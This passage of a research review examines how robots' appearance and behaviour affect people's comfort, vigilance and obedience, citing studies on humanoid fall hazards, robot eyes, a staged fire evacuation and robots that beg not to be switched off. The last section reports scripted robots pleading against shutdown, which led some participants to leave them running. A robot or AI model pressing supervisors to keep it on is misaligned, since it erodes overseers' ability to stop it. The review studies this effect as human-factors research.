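In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) tested how close 41 people would let a humanoid robot come. Each person sat in a chair while the robot, which was 1.18 metres tall and weighed about 30 kilograms, walked towards them at 0.4 metres per second. They clicked a mouse to stop it when it had come as close as they found comfortable. Each person saw the robot approach with its arms in each of four positions, in both a narrow room and a wide one.

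| Reach of the hands beyond the torso | Stopping distance, narrow room | Stopping distance, wide room | Reach that the earlier stop didn't offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm (arms down) | 62 cm | 66 cm | – |
| 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 15–19 cm |
| 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 21–22 cm |
| 45 cm (arms straight out) | 98 cm | 98 cm | 9–14 cm |

The robot's posture clearly changed what people did. It also changed their comfort, which averaged about 4.2 out of 7 with the robot's arms down and 3.0 with them straight out. But people allowed for only part of the extra reach. With the arms straight out, the robot's hands ended up 9 to 14 centimetres closer to the person than the front of its torso did with the arms down. People may have judged the distance by the torso or minded the hands less, and Gao and colleagues can't tell which.

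People were slightly less comfortable in the narrow room, and their pupils widened more, which can be a sign of arousal or mental effort. But the room had no detectable effect on when they stopped the robot. Afterwards, 29 of the 41 people said the sound of the robot's approach had influenced when they stopped it. The experiment didn't vary the sound, so this is only weak evidence that noise makes a robot more threatening.

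Gao and colleagues asked people to click to stop the robot when they began to feel uncomfortable. The clicks therefore show where discomfort begins, but not whether an uneasy supervisor would press a stop button without being asked.

### Safe Spot: a dominant and a submissive robot

In *Safe Spot* (2024), Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues tested whether a robot's posture and gait affect how people walk past it. They programmed Spot either to trot on straight legs with its arm raised ("dominant") or to crawl on bent legs with its arm pulled in ("submissive"). Both versions had a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and a half-metre safety margin around obstacles.

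Twenty-one people each walked past Spot 32 times, 16 times head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide and 16 times at an intersection where their path crossed the robot's. They met each version eight times in each setting, in random order, and didn't know in advance that there were two versions. Motion trackers recorded their paths.

| Comparison | Average safety ratings (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Submissive or dominant robot | 3.5 or 3.2 |
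| Crossing or head-on encounter | 3.5 or 3.2 |
| Had seen Spot only in the media, or had met it in person | 3.5 or 3.3 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but people's movements did not differ detectably between the two versions. In the corridor, people came about equally close to both. At the intersection, they crossed before the robot in 81.5 percent of trials, and its posture had no detectable effect on how often they did so.

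A difference of 0.3 points may be too small to change how anyone walks. Or people may have had little choice, because the corridor left them almost no room to keep further away and the researchers had told them not to collide with the robot. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would ignore a dominant posture in an open hall.

Participants' comments suggest that some of them misread the robot's body. One felt intimidated when the raised robot "matched" their eye level, but people had mistaken the hand at the end of its arm for its face. Another assumed that the lower robot was more cautious and would detect them in time, though crouching doesn't improve a robot's sensors. That participant may still have been right to feel safer, because crouching lowers the robot's centre of mass.

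A third participant saw the crouch as the posture of an animal stalking its prey. Still, not everyone who fears dogs will fear a robot shaped like one. In a survey about robotic guide dogs, *Do Looks Matter?* (2025), nine of the 24 sighted people who said they feared or disliked dogs expected to feel more comfortable with a robot dog than with a real one.

Weapons may also have shaped how people see four-legged robots. Hashimoto and colleagues mention an art collective that mounted a paintball gun on the four-legged robot Spot and let strangers control it over the internet. They also cite Moses and Ford's analysis of Twitter posts, in which opinion of these robots swung between excitement and fear of "killing robots" as the media coverage changed. The analysis shows what people post online, and people may react differently to an unarmed robot in a corridor.

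People who had met Spot before felt slightly less safe than those who had not, contrary to what Hashimoto and colleagues expected. The groups had 11 and 10 people and may have differed in other ways. Experience can also give people good reasons to be wary, and one participant felt less comfortable near Spot after it seemed to stumble. Similarly, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) found in *Integrating Perceptions* that people playing casualties felt less safe over repeated trials in which a rescue robot carried them.

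### Heart and skin responses to robots indoors

People may be stressed without saying so or changing their path. In *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024) fitted 17 people with a chest sensor that recorded their heartbeat and a wristband that measured changes in sweating. Participants sat in an apartment while the four-legged robot Spot, alone or with the smaller Go1, walked through or searched it. They watched a relaxing nature video before and after the eight trials as a baseline.

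Signs of stress rose when the robots were present and fell afterwards. People showed more signs of stress when the robots walked through the apartment than when the robots searched it. Two robots seemed more stressful than one when the researchers pooled everyone's data, but the difference wasn't significant when they compared each person's responses to one robot and to two. Sitting with another person made no detectable difference to stress.

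This is good evidence that people's bodies react to robots walking around them, but weaker evidence of fear. Interest and surprise can also make people sweat. The robots were compared with a relaxing nature video, so a person walking through the room or a noisy vacuum cleaner might have produced a similar response. Gupta and colleagues didn't vary the robots' appearance, so their results can't show whether a friendlier-looking robot would have been less stressful.

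### Why a full-size walking robot is dangerous

A wheeled robot usually stays upright when it stops, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing. Brooks explains in a 2025 essay on humanoids that most of them balance with powerful motors that push a lot of energy into the body as soon as it starts to tip. If the robot recovers, its legs release that energy into the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs can swing freely at high speed and hit anyone in the way. Losing power can also make the robot fall, so a supervisor who cuts the power to stop it may bring it down on someone.

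Size makes this much worse. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass goes up eight times, and Brooks estimates that the energy needed to balance it goes up at least as much. The energy released when a robot topples is

energy = mass × gravity × drop in the centre of mass.

If a robot is scaled up to twice its height, its mass goes up eight times and its centre of mass drops twice as far in a fall, so the fall releases 16 times as much energy. If the centre of mass of the 30-kilogram humanoid in the stopping experiment dropped half a metre, the fall would release about 150 joules. A version scaled up to 1.77 metres would weigh about 100 kilograms and release nearly 750 joules. A manufacturer could make it lighter, but people who have stood safely beside a small humanoid may still badly underestimate the danger of a large one.

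Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He doesn't show how he arrived at the figure, but it is further than such a robot could reach if it fell over, and it leaves some room for a stumble. He was once too close to a Digit robot when it fell, and he hasn't dared go near a walking one since.

Keeping a distance from a robot protects people better than watching it carefully. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids from research papers, industrial demonstrations and online videos. These events included 18 falls onto a person, 15 strikes by an arm or torso and 10 by a swinging leg. In the typical fall onto a person, a foot slipped, the torso jerked and the body tipped sideways, all within about 1.2 seconds, which leaves someone nearby very little time to notice and step back. The collection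 can't show how often such accidents happen, because it has no record of the hours in which nothing went wrong. Goswami, Yun and colleagues (2014), in *Direction-Changing Fall Control of Humanoid Robots*, called falls rare but potentially catastrophic, and designed software to change the direction in which a robot falls.

Some of the cues that frighten people are signs of danger. Speed and coming round a corner are much better signs than a "face" at eye level. A robot moving four times as fast has 16 times as much kinetic energy, though the people watching Spot raised their ratings by only 0.28 points. A robot that comes round a corner gives people less time to react, whatever it looks like.

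Engineers can also reduce a hazard without finding out whether people feel safer. Nguyen and colleagues describe a system that keeps the pressing force of a Unitree G1 humanoid's hug between 5 and 15 newtons, but its developers didn't measure how safe people felt.

### Incidents in public

The best-known recent accident involved a robot that looked more silly than frightening. In 2026, a G1 robot in a clown wig was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, when a kindergarten boy leaned in close and its spinning kick hit him in the stomach. He doubled over in pain but was not seriously hurt, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). Most of the children watching soon went back to enjoying the show.

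Prada also reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, even perfect reliability would not have protected the boy, because the robot performed the kick correctly and nothing stopped it when he came within range.

*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes two similar accidents in China. In March, a G1 injured a child at a festival in Shanxi when it swung its arm during a dance. At a robot sports event, another robot left its track and ran into a spectator. Robots also crash when no one is in the way. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes one that hit a wall while training for a competition and fell on its back in a shower of sparks.

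These are news reports, and the accounts of the kick are based largely on a video. Accidents at shows are also much more likely to appear online than accidents behind a factory fence, so the reports are weak evidence of which setting is more dangerous.

### When is it useful to be afraid?

A robot that alarms people may get little work done because they keep stopping it. In Gao and colleagues' data, about 36 percent of people would have stopped a robot by the time it came within 1.10 metres with its arms straight out, compared with about 8 percent if its arms were down. Fear can also cause accidents, since a worker who jumps away from one robot may land in the path of another. Eight of the 126 events in Wen's collection were startle reactions.

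The extra stops might be justified. The robot was 1.18 metres tall, so it could have hit the person from 1.10 metres away if it toppled forward. On average, participants let it come closer than that in every posture. They were sitting in a laboratory where the researchers had an emergency stop, but people who felt equally comfortable beside a larger robot would be taking a serious risk.

The right amount of wariness also depends on how long a person stays within the robot's reach. Suppose a humanoid falls once every 1,000 hours of walking, a quarter of its falls are toward the person nearby, and an injury counts as a loss of 100,000 units.

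| Person | Time within reach | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | 5 seconds | about 0.03 units |
| Co-worker | 8 hours | 200 units |

A detour that takes 1 unit of effort is worthwhile for the passer-by only if the robot falls about 30 times as often. The co-worker should be willing to put in up to 200 units of effort a shift to stay out of reach. Yet the robot looks equally frightening to both at first, and its appearance may even affect the passer-by more, because the passer-by has no other information about it, while the co-worker gets used to it.

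A harmless appearance has the opposite problem, because it can draw people closer to a robot that is just as dangerous. Molan and colleagues point to a similar effect in driving, where crash rates rose among new drivers who had learned to control a skid, perhaps because the training made them feel safer and take more risks. The robot's clown wig may have had this effect on the boy in Xinjiang, although he might have leaned in just as close without it.

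For a light, slow, wheeled robot, alarming people is probably a bigger problem than falsely reassuring them, and a reassuring design is likely to do more good than harm. For a heavy robot on two legs, false reassurance is probably worse, because a needless detour takes only a few seconds, while a robot that falls on someone can cripple them. Even so, a menacing design isn't a good safety measure, because it would frighten people just as much when the robot was switched off and lying on the floor.

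## Do people watch a human-like robot less carefully?

There is no good evidence yet that people watch a robot less carefully because it looks human. Eyes on an industrial robot can draw people's gaze away from its arm, and people feel somewhat less responsible for work they share with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one. Either effect could weaken oversight, but researchers have mostly measured where people look and how they feel, and have rarely counted the faults people miss.

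### Complacency and distraction

A supervisor can't stop a failure they haven't noticed, so measuring how people watch a robot tests oversight more directly than asking whether they trust it. Researchers can track people's gaze, or plant faults and count how many of them people notice. Gaze is easier to record, but someone can look straight at a gripper and still miss a loose grip.

A supervisor who is watching a robot isn't watching anything else, so it makes sense to watch a robot less if it seldom fails. Complacency means watching a machine less than its reliability warrants because one assumes it will work. It should do the most harm when the supervisor has other work to do, since someone with nothing else to look at can watch even a machine they trust completely. The questionnaire study by Singh and colleagues showed that asking people how complacent they are is a poor substitute for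 observing their behavior.

A human-like form could make a robot seem competent, so that the supervisor turns to other work. Its face could also draw the supervisor's gaze away from the gripper. An eye tracker that recorded only total time spent looking at the robot would show a decrease in the first case and perhaps an increase in the second, although the supervisor could miss a dropped part in both. Accurate information about the robot's reliability should reduce complacency, but it wouldn't make the face less distracting.

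### Eyes as decoration

Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021) ran the experiment most relevant to distraction. They tested Sawyer, a one-armed industrial robot, with and without animated eyes on the screen above its arm. People judged the robot less reliable when it had eyes. The eyes made no significant difference to people's trust behaviour while the robot worked without faults, but that behaviour fell more steeply after a failure when the robot had eyes. The eyes also drew people's attention away from the areas where the work was happening.

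Distraction explains these results better than the idea that a face makes people complacent by making a robot seem competent. People who thought the robot less reliable had more reason to watch its work, yet they looked at the relevant areas less. People also gained little from looking at the eyes, because the eye movements were decorative and didn't correspond to what the arm was doing.

Roesler and Onnasch came closer to measuring how carefully people check a robot's work in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*. A Sawyer robot handed boxes of Lego bricks to 44 people, mostly students, who assembled the bricks into a mock circuit board. The robot first shone a light into each box as if inspecting the parts. Participants then had to check the colours again against a model, so anyone who trusted the robot's inspection could save time by checking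 less carefully. For some participants, the robot had moving eyes and the instructions introduced it as a colleague named Tom. For the others, it displayed the manufacturer's logo and the instructions described it as a tool.

On average, people rated the robot with eyes as 74 percent reliable and the plain one as 83 percent reliable. The time they took to assemble and check a board didn't differ significantly between the two designs. That time fell by about 28 percent over the first eight boxes, but people may have been checking less or just getting better at building with Lego.

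This is weak evidence that the eyes had no effect on checking. The robot twice handed over a box with a brick of the wrong colour, which gave people good reason to check more carefully, but they didn't slow down afterwards. The time per board may therefore be a poor measure of how well they checked. People also didn't rate the robot with eyes as more human-like than the other. With about 22 people per design, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.85 standard deviations or more.

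Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *The robot eyes don’t have it*, tested 38 people in virtual reality. A simulated two-armed Baxter robot passed them tools across a table, with eyes on its screen in half of the trials and the screen switched off in the rest. When the robot had eyes, people rated their trust 0.07 points higher on a 5-point scale and took longer to complete the handovers, though the difference in time was barely statistically significant.

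Pilacinski and colleagues suggest that the eyes may have distracted people, which is plausible, but they didn't report where people looked. Participants could take the tool at any point during the robot's reach, so some may have waited longer because they were watching its face, and others because they were being careful. Brighter light could explain why people's pupils were smaller, since the eyes appeared on an otherwise dark screen, but the researchers took it as a sign that people were less comfortable with the eyes. The trust result is easier to interpret because a change of 0.07 points is too small to matter much to a supervisor.

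### Can useful eyes repay the attention they take?

A robot's eyes might be worth watching if they showed where it was about to move. *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* (Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt, 2023) compared several designs on a computer screen, without a real robot. Each of 39 people saw arrows, photographed human eyes or one of two simplified drawings of eyes, then pressed a key to identify a small letter. The letter appeared where the cue had pointed in about four out of five trials.

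People responded 54 to 101 milliseconds faster with the drawn eyes than with the photographs, but the researchers reported no significant advantage over arrows. When the letter did not appear where the cue pointed, people were 142 milliseconds slower on average. A designer who wants eyes to direct attention therefore has no reason to make them realistic, and should expect them to slow people down when they look the wrong way.

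The same approach had mixed results with a real robot. In Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, 42 people watched a Sawyer arm move towards one of six coloured squares. They picked the square on a tablet as soon as they could tell which it was, then spent the remaining time on a memory task that competed for their attention. The robot's screen showed eyes, arrows or nothing. Nobody had told the participants that the eyes and arrows pointed to the next target.

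People who saw the eyes looked at the correct square about 0.4 seconds sooner than people who saw a blank screen, but they didn't pick it any faster. Some had trouble telling whether the cue meant the near or the far row. In two trials the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square, and only 9 of the 28 people who had these cues noticed. If most people ignore a signal, it helps them little and they are unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

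In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026), the researchers explained and demonstrated the cues and made them easier to read. They ran this new version twice, with 42 people each time. This time, people who saw the eyes picked the square faster, by 0.7 to 0.9 seconds shortly before the wrong cues, and 47 of the 56 people who saw eyes or arrows noticed the mismatch. Because the cues had also changed, the improvement can't be credited to the explanation alone, but telling people what a robot's signals mean takes little effort.

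The benefit came at a price. The table shows how many times people's gaze came to rest on the screen and on the arm during six movements, averaged over the part of the session that included the wrong cues:

| Robot's screen | Looks at screen, first run | Looks at screen, second run | Looks at arm, first run | Looks at arm, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 15.9 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 18.4 |
| Arrows | 12.9 | 12.5 | 23.6 | 25.3 |
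| Blank | 3.4 | 4.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |

When the robot had eyes, people looked at its arm about a third less often in the first run and a quarter less often in the second. The eye tracker couldn't follow the moving arm, so these counts include some looks at the background behind it. Arrows also made people look at the arm less in the first run, which suggests that people will look at any useful display, not just a face.

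Looking at the arm less wasn't necessarily complacent, because the eyes revealed the target sooner than the arm did. After the two wrong cues, people whose robot had eyes went back to watching the arm more and lost their speed advantage, which partly returned in later trials without errors. They were adjusting their attention to how reliable the cue was, as a well-calibrated supervisor would.

They could do so easily because the arm showed within seconds that the eyes had been wrong. A real robot's mistakes may be harder to spot. If the same software chooses the target for both the eyes and the arm, a robot that has picked the wrong basket will look at that basket and then reach for it, and a supervisor who doesn't know which basket is correct won't notice the mistake. The eyes, like legible movement, also give no warning that the robot is about to drop something. Eyes like these are therefore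 probably more useful to a co-worker who needs to know where the arm is going next than to a supervisor whose job is to spot drops.

### Do people feel less responsible beside a human-like robot?

People may also watch a robot less carefully if they feel it shares responsibility for the result. In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) tested whether a robot's appearance affects this feeling. Each of 292 students spent about 20 minutes collecting parts from drawers with a partner called Chip, who knew where everything was. Chip was a man, a robot with a face, hair and clothes, or the same robot in a silver metal casing. The instructions described Chip as the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate.

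The man who played the human Chip also secretly steered the robot and spoke for it, following the same script each time. The two robots therefore behaved much the same, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of appearance. About a fifth of the students who worked with a robot suspected that it wasn't autonomous, but leaving them out didn't change the pattern of results.

Students felt less responsible for the task when they worked with the human-like robot than with the machine-like one, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. They also gave the human-like robot more credit for successes but no more blame for errors. They felt most responsible when the robot was both machine-like and their subordinate.

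Hinds and colleagues reasoned that people would share responsibility with a human-like robot as they do with a person. If so, working with a real person should have lowered the students' sense of responsibility at least as much as working with the human-like robot. But students who worked with the man rated their own responsibility at 4.81 out of 7 on average, almost the same as the 4.83 for the two robots combined. The published correlation implies averages of roughly 4.6 for the human-like robot and 5.0 for the metal one, which puts the man in between. Perhaps the metal robot made people feel more responsible than usual because they thought of it as a tool, and the human-like robot did little to reduce their sense of responsibility.

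Someone who feels less responsible may count a missed failure as a smaller loss and so, by the checking rule, stop checking sooner, but the experiment doesn't show that this happened. The researchers built five problems into the task, such as a drawer with too few parts of the right colour, and measured reliance by whether students consulted Chip about them. Students relied on the two robots about equally, scoring 4.60 out of 5 with the human-like one and 4.42 with the other. But whether students consulted a robot doesn't show how carefully they checked its answers. How much they relied on it was also almost unrelated to how responsible they felt.

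Hinds and colleagues still recommend machine-like designs for robots that are likely to be unreliable, and human-like designs only where complacency isn't a major concern. This is a sensible precaution when a human-like design has no other benefit.

### Students, short sessions and one robot at a time

Most participants in these experiments were students or other young volunteers, who worked with one robot for an hour or less. None of the experiments tested trained supervisors or remote operators responsible for several robots. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch call for tests with experienced industrial workers.

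Experience could change the results in either direction. A robot's eyes may stop distracting people after a week, and a trained supervisor knows which parts of the job tend to go wrong. Supervisors are also formally responsible for the robot's work, so its appearance may affect their sense of responsibility less than it affects a student's. But complacency has far more time to develop over months of nearly faultless work than in a 40-minute session in which the robot's eyes are wrong in 2 of 38 movements.

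Remote operators may see only the view from the robot's own cameras. In that case, the robot's face can't distract them, but they may still remember its appearance and judge its abilities by it. They also have to divide their attention between machines, so any complacency is likely to do more harm.

A factory could test whether a robot's face affects how carefully supervisors watch it by showing eyes on its robots' screens during some shifts and leaving the screens blank during others. If supervisors normally catch 80 percent of dropped baskets, researchers would need about 290 drops with each version to have a good chance of detecting a decline to 70 percent, or more if supervisors differ a lot from one another. A robot that carries 480 baskets a shift and drops 2 percent of them would take about 30 shifts per version to produce that many drops. Five such robots could complete both versions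 in about 12 shifts.

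## Does appearance make people obey a robot or hesitate to stop it?

A supervisor who notices a robot going wrong still has to ignore its instructions or stop it. In experiments, many people follow robots they have seen fail, and some leave a robot running because it asks them to. There is little evidence that a human-like body causes either behavior. The words a robot speaks and the job it seems to have matter more than its shape.

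### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known demonstration of over-trust in a robot is a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which Paul Robinette and colleagues describe in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room. For half of the 26 participants, the robot guided them badly on the way. It went into the wrong room, for example, and travelled in a circle twice, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*

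While the participants were reading a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

The researchers tested worse failures on another 16 people. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, Robinette told R&D World. Everyone in the main experiment followed it, so 11 of the 16 in the later trials must have as well. The only people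 who didn't follow the robot had seen it make an error during the emergency. A supervisor might likewise disregard a fault from ten minutes ago once the robot seems to be working again.

The main experiment was too small to show that the robot's earlier mistakes made no difference, because only 13 people had seen it guide badly. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a 5 percent chance that all 13 would follow it.

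Participants also had some reason to follow the robot. It pointed to a real exit, and only a third of them noticed the doorway they had come in by, according to *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* by Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues. The dark room is better evidence of over-trust because it had no visible exit, and most people sent there still didn't leave the way they had come in.

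### Why did everyone follow it?

The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure once people were under time pressure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) report that a single mistake could greatly reduce trust.

But people may also have followed the robot because they didn't believe they were in danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers raised this possibility themselves, and also suggested that participants were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Someone who thinks a fire is fake risks little by following a bad guide, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do in a real one.

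Washburn and colleagues add two explanations from psychology. First, people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one. In a classic experiment, housewives who had answered a telephone survey were twice as likely to let a team of men into their homes to list their household products. Volunteering for a robot experiment could have the same effect. Second, people who are concentrating on one thing can miss another in plain view, such as an exit.

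In one experiment, students delivered packages around a library with a robot leading the way. When the robot stopped at an emergency exit and beeped, nobody opened the door. Many participants didn't know what the robot was prompting them to do, so this isn't clear evidence of good judgement. At another stop, half of the participants noticed a nearby emergency exit when the robot was less engaging, but none did when it was more engaging. The numbers were small, but the result suggests that an engaging robot can distract people from an alternative to following it.

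Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns that laboratory results may not carry over to real emergencies, when people are frightened and confused. In another team's simulated evacuation, also with a real robot, only about 12 percent of evacuees followed it. Perhaps people in a crowd follow one another instead, whereas Robinette's volunteers had no other evacuees to copy.

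None of these explanations depends on what the robot looked like. The researchers varied how well the robot had guided people, but never its form. By the test in the first section, the experiment is therefore evidence that people can over-trust a robot, but not that its body made them do so. A more human-like robot couldn't have attracted more followers in the main experiment, since everyone followed the plain one. The dark-room trials would be a better place to try different bodies, because people there disagreed about what to do.

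*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), the home robot study from the first section, has the same problem because it varied whether the robot worked properly, not how it looked. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but obeyed it about as often. When the robot asked people to pour orange juice on a plant, 27 of the 40 did, and according to Washburn and colleagues none of them gave the robot's authority as a reason. This is weak evidence against the authority explanation, although a robot in a living room may not command the same respect as a guide in a fire.

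Salem and colleagues found that people's willingness to comply with a request depended on whether they could undo its effects. If supervisors think the same way, they may question a request to scrap a part more readily than one to move it to another shelf, whatever the robot looks like.

### A robot disguised as a delivery service

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) changed a robot's appearance. They put a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, outside locked student dormitories at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. A hidden operator controlled it. The robot was plain for some people, while for others it carried a clear box of cookies with the name of a fictional company, Robot Grub, and also said it was making a delivery.

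| Robot and request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Disguised, asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Plain, asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

The disguise made people who were alone about four times as likely to help, but it changed the robot's apparent job rather than its body. The robot also said something different, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the box from the effect of the words. People who were alone when they met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for. Almost everyone who met the disguised one thought it was delivering cookies.

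A sign may have had a similar effect in the staged fire. Booth and colleagues note that several participants, when asked why they had ignored a simpler way out, mentioned the lit "Emergency Guide Robot" sign. A logo or a sign is easy to copy, so it is poor evidence that a robot is where it should be. Bystanders usually have only the sign to go by, though a supervisor can check the work schedule.

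The disguise changed behaviour without changing trust scores. People who met the plain robot at the entrance rated their trust in autonomous systems at 3.10 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.06 for those who met the disguised one. The question was about autonomous systems in general, so it may have missed a change in trust towards this robot.

Fifteen individuals or groups mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and 13 of them helped it, including 7 of the 8 individuals. The researchers counted people who mentioned a bomb either at the door or in the interview afterwards, when they were asked about their concerns, so some may have thought of it only in the interview. Booth and colleagues suggest that those who thought of it earlier assumed someone else would deal with the danger, since the dormitories had security guards. If so, a supervisor who knows that a colleague is also watching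 a robot might be slower to stop it.

People sometimes hold a door open for a robot for reasons other than trust. One student did it only to share a video of the robot. People also let human strangers into secure areas. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. No human stranger asked to enter the dormitories, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are more lenient towards robots than towards human strangers.

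### Do people obey a more human-like robot for longer?

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of whether people obey human-like robots more, in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*. Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach gave them feedback. They could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practising, finally saying this was "absolutely essential". The wording came from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger electric shocks. The researchers measured how long participants practised between their first and fifth requests.

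The coach was a person, a NAO robot, a Roomba with a camera on top, or, in the second study only, a Baxter robot about six feet tall. The first study tested 60 civilians, and the second tested 91 cadets from the US Air Force Academy.

| Coach | Human-likeness (0 to 100) | Extra practice, civilians | Extra practice, cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| NAO | 46 | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
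| Baxter | 27 | – | 7.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba | less than 1 | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |

People obeyed the human coach much longer than any of the robots, but the differences between the robots weren't statistically significant. In both studies, people practised slightly longer with the Roomba than with NAO. The robots shared a synthetic voice and a script, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of form. But with only 20 to 27 people per coach, it could reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations.

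Physical presence had a weak effect. In the first study, people practised for an average of 15.6 minutes when the coach, robot or human, was in the room and 11.7 minutes when it appeared on live video. The difference was just short of statistical significance, but became significant when the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before first asking to stop. Haring and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues in which people followed a robot's suggestions more when it used gaze, gestures and closeness than when it used only its voice. How a robot uses its body may therefore affect compliance more than the body's shape does.

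It is hard to say how much of the ten minutes or so was due to the robot coaches, because nobody practised without a coach and some people may have kept going to satisfy the experimenter. Ten more minutes of harmless practice is also very different from obeying a dangerous instruction. The researchers didn't test a lifelike android, which people might treat more like the human coach.

The main risk for a supervisor may be that a robot talks them out of ending a job. Few factory robots argue with their supervisors, but one could easily announce that it has nearly finished and should continue. This evidence suggests that a box-shaped robot with wheels and a loudspeaker could delay a supervisor about as effectively as a small humanoid.

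### Switching off a robot that begs

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played a puzzle game for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with an animated cat's face. The researchers had told them they would have to switch it off afterwards, which would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the time came, the robot begged to stay on. As participants turned a dial to switch it off, its speech slowed, like that of the computer being shut down in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

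The robot gave either good or poor advice in the game, and was either polite or pushy. These are the average times that people took to switch it off:

| | Pushy robot | Polite robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor advice | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Good advice | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

All 38 people in the analysis eventually switched the robot off. Some talked to it first, and Bartneck told KAZU (2013) that people would apologise, insist that they had to switch it off, and "still wouldn't do it".

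Pity could explain the hesitation, but so could a sensible reluctance to destroy something useful by permanently erasing a helpful adviser. Each group also had only 8 to 11 people, so a few very slow participants could have raised an average considerably. The robot looked the same and begged in the same way in every group, so the differences came from its earlier behaviour.

A later experiment, *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?* (Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, 2009), compared two robot bodies. In Kyoto, 62 students played the same game with either iCat or Robovie II, a 114-centimetre robot with arms and a more human-like body. Both robots gave equally good advice and used the same words to beg not to be switched off. People rated Robovie as more intelligent, but the time they hesitated before switching the robot off didn't differ significantly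 between the two. The published statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.5 either way, so a moderate effect of form remains possible. iCat also has a very expressive face, which people looked at more, so the experiment compared a face with a body rather than a human-like robot with a plain machine.

Speech has a clearer effect. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people plan a week's activities and answer questions with a NAO robot. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

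| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Left the robot on | 13 of 43 (30%) | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| Average hesitation of those who switched it off | 10.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The timing began after the robot had finished speaking, so people weren't slower simply because they were listening to it. Among the 14 who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. (Some gave more than one reason.)

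People took an average of 14.4 seconds to switch off a robot that objected if it had been businesslike until then, and 6.2 seconds if it had chatted and joked. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that the sudden outburst clashed with the impression people had formed. Working robots are normally businesslike too, so an emotional message from one might surprise a supervisor. Every participant met the same NAO, so the experiment doesn't show whether the plea would have delayed people as much if it had come from a robot arm.

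Explicit instructions seem to make people more willing to ignore a robot's plea. In the 2007 experiment, switching the robot off was part of the task, and everyone did it, while Horstmann and colleagues left the choice to the participants. They also describe a version of Milgram's experiment with a robot as the victim, in which every participant followed instructions to give it the strongest electric shock, although many were uncomfortable. A supervisor with a clear rule about when to press stop may therefore hesitate but still press it, while one who has to use their own judgement may find a reason to let the robot carry on.

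### Does a human-like body make people feel for a robot?

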